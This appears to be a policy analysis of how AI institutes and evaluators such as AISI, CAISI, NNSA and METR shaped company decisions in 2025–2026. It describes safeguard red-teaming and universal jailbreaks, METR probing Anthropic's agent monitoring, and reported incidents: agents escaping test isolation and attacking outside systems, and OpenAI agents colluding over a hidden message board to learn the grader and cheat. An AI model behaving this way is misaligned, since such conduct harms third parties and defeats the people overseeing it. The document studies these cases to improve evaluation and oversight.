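Ten governments' institutes try to make their results comparable through a network that started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK and US institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. The network's new name fits what its members can agree on, which includes testing methods, such as how many times to repeat a test, even when they disagree sharply about how to regulate AI.

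The guidance that the network published in July 2026 reflects this, because it doesn't cover how to interpret results and so leaves members free to draw their own conclusions. Two governments could follow it, get the same score and respond in opposite ways without either breaking a commitment. The guidance advises evaluators and reports no findings about a model, so it gives governments no result to act on. Any influence will have to come later, for example if the standards that AISI prepares for the G20 draw on it and governments then write those standards into their own rules.

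### Expertise, clearance and proximity

Even where officials clearly used an institute's results, we can't simply credit the design of the tests. AISI differs from an outside evaluator in several other ways. It employs specialists whom officials already trust. Its staff with security clearance can tell the NCSC things they could never publish, and learn from it how real attackers behave. And because the institute is part of the government, its directors can write to the Prime Minister on a Sunday and be quoted in Parliament the next day, while a non-profit with equally good evidence might wait weeks for a meeting with a junior official.

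All of this would help even if AISI designed every test alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a result as striking as Zero Energy, the NCSC would issue a warning 95% of the time if AISI had consulted it on the test's design, and 85% of the time if AISI had only sent it the report. Consultation would then account for about one in ten of the warnings issued after the NCSC was consulted. For a less striking result, the figures might be 40% and 10%, and consultation would account for three-quarters of those warnings. The cases that make the news are mostly striking ones, where consultation can make the least difference.

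AISI's history allows a rough comparison. In April, AISI gave the security advice on the Mythos result itself. It then built harder cyber tests, including Zero Energy, in consultation with the NCSC, and in December the NCSC issued a warning on the day of the result. Consultation may have made the NCSC more willing to speak publicly. But the December models had also beaten a much better-defended network, and the two organisations were publishing joint advice before either result came out. With only one result before the consultation and one after, and so much else changing in between, it is unclear which of these explains the NCSC's warning.

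A better comparison would be with agencies that read the Zero Energy report but had no part in the test. The network's other members have their own cyber security agencies, with experts and cleared staff. If most of those agencies issued similar warnings within a few weeks, a public report was enough and the NCSC's involvement in the design probably added little. If only the NCSC issued one, the case for involvement would be stronger, though the NCSC's close relationship with AISI could still explain part of the difference.

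## How AI companies have used findings from evaluators who work with them

A company can act on an evaluation faster than any government. It can fix a flaw, for instance by retraining a filter that lets harmful requests through, or delay, restrict or cancel the model's release. A fix usually takes some engineers' time and improves the product, while a delay costs revenue and may let a rival launch first.

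A record of fixing flaws is therefore weak evidence that a company would hold back a model. Suppose that companies willing to delay a launch over a serious finding fix 95% of ordinary flaws, and that other companies fix 85%. An outsider who starts out 50% confident that a company would delay should become only 53% confident after learning that it fixed an ordinary flaw.

### Joint safeguard testing in 2025

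On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how AISI and CAISI had been attacking their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In one, AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of the usual guardrails, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also switched off some protections so AISI could test others separately.

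Teams from AISI and OpenAI met about once a week from May until after both products launched in the summer. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, fixed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the automated filters that label content as harmful or harmless.

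In the other project, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Together they could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's specialists first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

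Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's own classifiers. Anthropic gave the testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' score for each attempted attack. At critical times the teams were in daily contact. Anthropic patched several weaknesses. After the testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets many different harmful requests past the safeguards, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of just blocking that one attack.

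Working with the companies helped the testers find flaws. They knew how the safeguards worked, so they could look in the most promising places, and repeated rounds let them check whether each repair had succeeded. It is less clear that collaboration made the companies more willing to act. Companies also fix flaws that strangers report through bug bounty programmes, and OpenAI would surely have repaired a flaw that let attackers impersonate its customers, no matter who found it.

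Such close access can also distort the results. AISI had information that real attackers lack, and OpenAI had disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, so some of the attacks would have been much harder in practice. But OpenAI tested its monitoring partly on jailbreaks it had used to improve that monitoring, which could overstate the improvement, because a filter can get better at blocking known attacks without getting much better at stopping new ones. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but AISI had spent months helping to improve them.

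OpenAI deliberately did not tie AISI's biological testing to any one launch. This gave the testers time to look for deeper problems, but left no set point at which a bad result would stop a release. Towards the end of the testing, AISI could apparently still find universal attacks, though these required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI may have been right to launch anyway, because its monitoring would probably have caught anyone developing such an attack. But neither company said how difficult an attack had to be before it would launch a model, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have caused a delay.

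### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, is closer to co-production. A private company cannot easily test whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the government keeps much of the necessary knowledge secret. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then helped Anthropic build a classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

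The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process. Using artificial prompts let them do this without Anthropic revealing its users' conversations or the NNSA revealing its secrets.

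The NNSA helped define the harm and judge the results, while Anthropic ran the tests and decided what to do with the classifier. Anthropic deployed it on a share of Claude's traffic. This is a clear instrumental use of the results, though adding a filter is a much easier decision than withholding a model.

In the tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, whereas dangerous nuclear conversations are rare in real use. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the tests used more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 may have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none out of 80.

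Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter. If ten of 100,000 real conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms while catching nine or ten dangerous conversations. After deployment, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

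The NNSA does not sell AI models, so it had no commercial reason to approve a weak classifier. But it tested the classifier against its own list of what was dangerous. If the list left out a kind of harm, both the classifier and the test could have missed it. A second group of nuclear experts could look for such gaps by writing test prompts without seeing the list.

### METR at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor and secure the AI agents the company uses internally. He wanted to know whether an agent pursuing its own aims could avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues call the exercise the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to systems and information and that its staff answered questions throughout.

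Rein found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours and had patched others by the time METR announced the exercise. Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but would not catch them all. Rein also suspected the system had at least five to 20 basic flaws that agents could exploit with the right information.

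METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One reason was that the models were poor attackers. Rein asked them to distinguish 16 good plans for subverting Anthropic's controls from 16 bad ones. The best model scored 59%, which someone guessing at random would match or beat about one time in five. A human specialist scored about 90% on a sample of 12 questions. METR's judgment could soon be outdated, because later models may be better attackers or know more about the monitoring. Rein said a substantial part of his confidence depended on agents not knowing how the system worked.

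Rein wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some METR colleagues received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May, as part of a wider report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues say METR did not need the companies' approval to publish that report but left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

METR did not describe any formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to fix a problem. Anthropic patched some of the flaws, but readers don't know how many it left alone or why. Leaving a flaw for a while may be reasonable. For example, Rein expected security improvements already under way to make one of the possible attacks unlikely.

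The assessment covered only part of Anthropic's safety work. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models undergoing cyber tests reached the internet through badly configured test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Charnock and colleagues knew of no attempt at an embedded assessment of the restrictions meant to contain agents. Anthropic later said it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

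### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed a more serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test so that they could cheat.

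Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models were involved, what instructions they had received, how they had reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair because the test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But the answer could also shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's training.

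OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The agreement excluded the questions that matter most for deciding whether OpenAI could safely carry on: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. As in the British survey of government research, the clearest influence of the party being examined was on the choice of questions.

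Working closely with OpenAI made the evaluators' answers more accurate. They had planned to spend two days on site, with about 285 transcripts of the agents' work. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back to resolve those questions. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a much fuller set. After six days they had reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which they believed covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The gaps in the data would have remained if the evaluators had received a single set of data and delivered a finished report.

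The evaluators still could not search OpenAI's infrastructure data directly or question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Because many of the transcripts were very long, the evaluators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, an OpenAI model whose own agents made up about 5% of the attackers. METR warned that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled the evaluators without their noticing. Using another company's model would have avoided part of this conflict of interest, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's system process the transcripts.

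METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Credits for analysing the data are less of a temptation than a fee that covers salaries, but the evaluators still depended on OpenAI for the tools they needed to finish the work in six days.

The evaluators and OpenAI both published on 26 August. The evaluators' analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's technical report was 37 (Fortune, 2026). The evaluators were free to describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to publish only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. METR said the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

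METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no evidence that it altered a substantive finding. But its admission is direct evidence that hoping for future access can affect how evaluators write, even when they take no fee.

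OpenAI's response to the incident went far beyond its 2025 repairs. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though some other research was slowly resuming. OpenAI also required monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

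These are the most costly decisions in any of the cases, but it is hard to credit them to the evaluators. OpenAI presented them as responses to the incident and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, and it would probably have paused training after its agents attacked another company even without METR's visit. The evaluators' agreement excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, and they did not see the company's report before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says only that their assessment informed its analysis, which suggests conceptual use.

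OpenAI also had an earlier warning that it failed to use. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. When agents caused a related outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. Staff removed the exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests. Working for the same company as the people who could have stopped the tests was not enough on its own to ensure that the team's warning led to action. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

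### Release decisions and unreported findings

None of the public accounts of these projects describes an evaluator's finding that delayed, restricted or cancelled a release. The closest is a claim by the British minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. Some of those fixes may have delayed a release, but Narayan gave no examples. AISI's parent department, DSIT (2026), reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, but that figure doesn't show what companies did with the results.

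The lack of delays may be innocent, since a company that can fix a flaw in a day has little reason to postpone a launch. The projects mostly tested safeguards, security and monitoring, which engineers can repair. If an evaluation finds that a model can help someone make a weapon, the company cannot fix that as easily and must either rely on safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI mentions that CAISI had been evaluating its models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities for more than a year, but all the changes it describes came from testing safeguards and product security. The capability results may have influenced decisions that OpenAI has not disclosed.

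Evaluators have the best chance of influencing a release if they test the model beforehand. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI lost the chance to influence safeguards before launch when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it in 2026.

Most of the evidence about what companies did with the findings comes from the companies. In 2025, AISI and NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, both referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. A company has reasons to publicise the flaws it has fixed and say nothing about the others. Some of this silence is responsible, because describing an open flaw could help attackers, but it makes the published record look better than the full one. If a company received 40 findings and described ten that it had acted on, readers would see ten successes and no failures, whether it had acted on 15 of the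 findings or all 40.

Companies could correct this without revealing technical details. They could publish how many findings they received at each level of severity, how many they fixed and how quickly, and how many they decided not to act on. Evaluators could check the totals against their own records.

### Terms for future embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues, a team led by staff at the research organisation GovAI, used the two embedded assessments to recommend what future ones should require. The table compares their main recommendations with what happened.

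| Term | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One evaluator for three weeks | Three evaluators for six days, over three visits | A continuous presence |
| Scope | Some monitoring and security systems | Seven questions about one incident | At least monitoring, security controls and model alignment |
| Access | Substantial access to relevant systems and staff | Transcripts, messages and nine researchers, but not the main model | The same access as employees who do similar work |
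| Publication | A private report, with more public detail in May | A detailed public report, with broad redaction rights for OpenAI | Detailed public reports at least every quarter, with editorial control for evaluators and narrow redaction rights |
| Response | Some quick fixes, with no formal escalation process described | Major changes, which the evaluators did not assess | A named executive who oversees the response, and escalation to the board |

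Under these terms, a company would give evaluators the relevant information they requested unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. One senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings. The company would publish which recommendations it accepted, when it would carry them out and why it rejected any others. It would then report on its progress.

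Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Charnock and colleagues propose eventually adding a route to government for the worst cases. A formal route might have helped in May, when OpenAI's early warning did not reach the right people, but it would not have been enough if those people had disagreed about how serious the warning was.

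Evaluators who stay at a company for years may judge it too leniently, so Charnock et al. suggest rotating them, making them wait before taking jobs at the company or its competitors, and asking colleagues who work elsewhere to review their findings. Rotation may need more qualified people than the field has.

Companies also have legal reasons to be wary. A court once ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes could become evidence in the same way. Charnock and colleagues consider letting a company withdraw before publication. The public would then learn only that an assessment had taken place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them suppress the findings that readers most need. The recommended terms do not include this option.

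The OpenAI assessment fell short of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on editorial control because the company had a broad right to redact. The Forum also wants assessments to involve several organisations that can report where they disagree. This one did not, since the researcher from Redwood was working under contract to METR and the team published a single report.

Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators continuously, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk-assessment staff. Under his plan, Anthropic could redact commercially sensitive information, among other things, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. This rule could be hard to apply, because evidence of a serious weakness may also be commercially sensitive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised evaluators employee-like access, while Elon Musk of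 xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

These promises go further than the industry's earlier position. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum gave companies reasons to use outside testing, but the companies' safety frameworks let them decide when they need it. Anthropic's framework calls for external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI's calls for it "when available and feasible". With that much discretion, a company can wait to invite evaluators until it expects good results. Continuous assessment would remove most of that choice.

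Even under all the recommended terms, a company could reject a finding and release the model anyway, as long as it explained why. A contract could also specify some consequences in advance. For example, if the monitoring missed more than a stated share of the evaluators' test attacks, the company would have to stop using the model internally until the evaluators confirmed that the problem was fixed.
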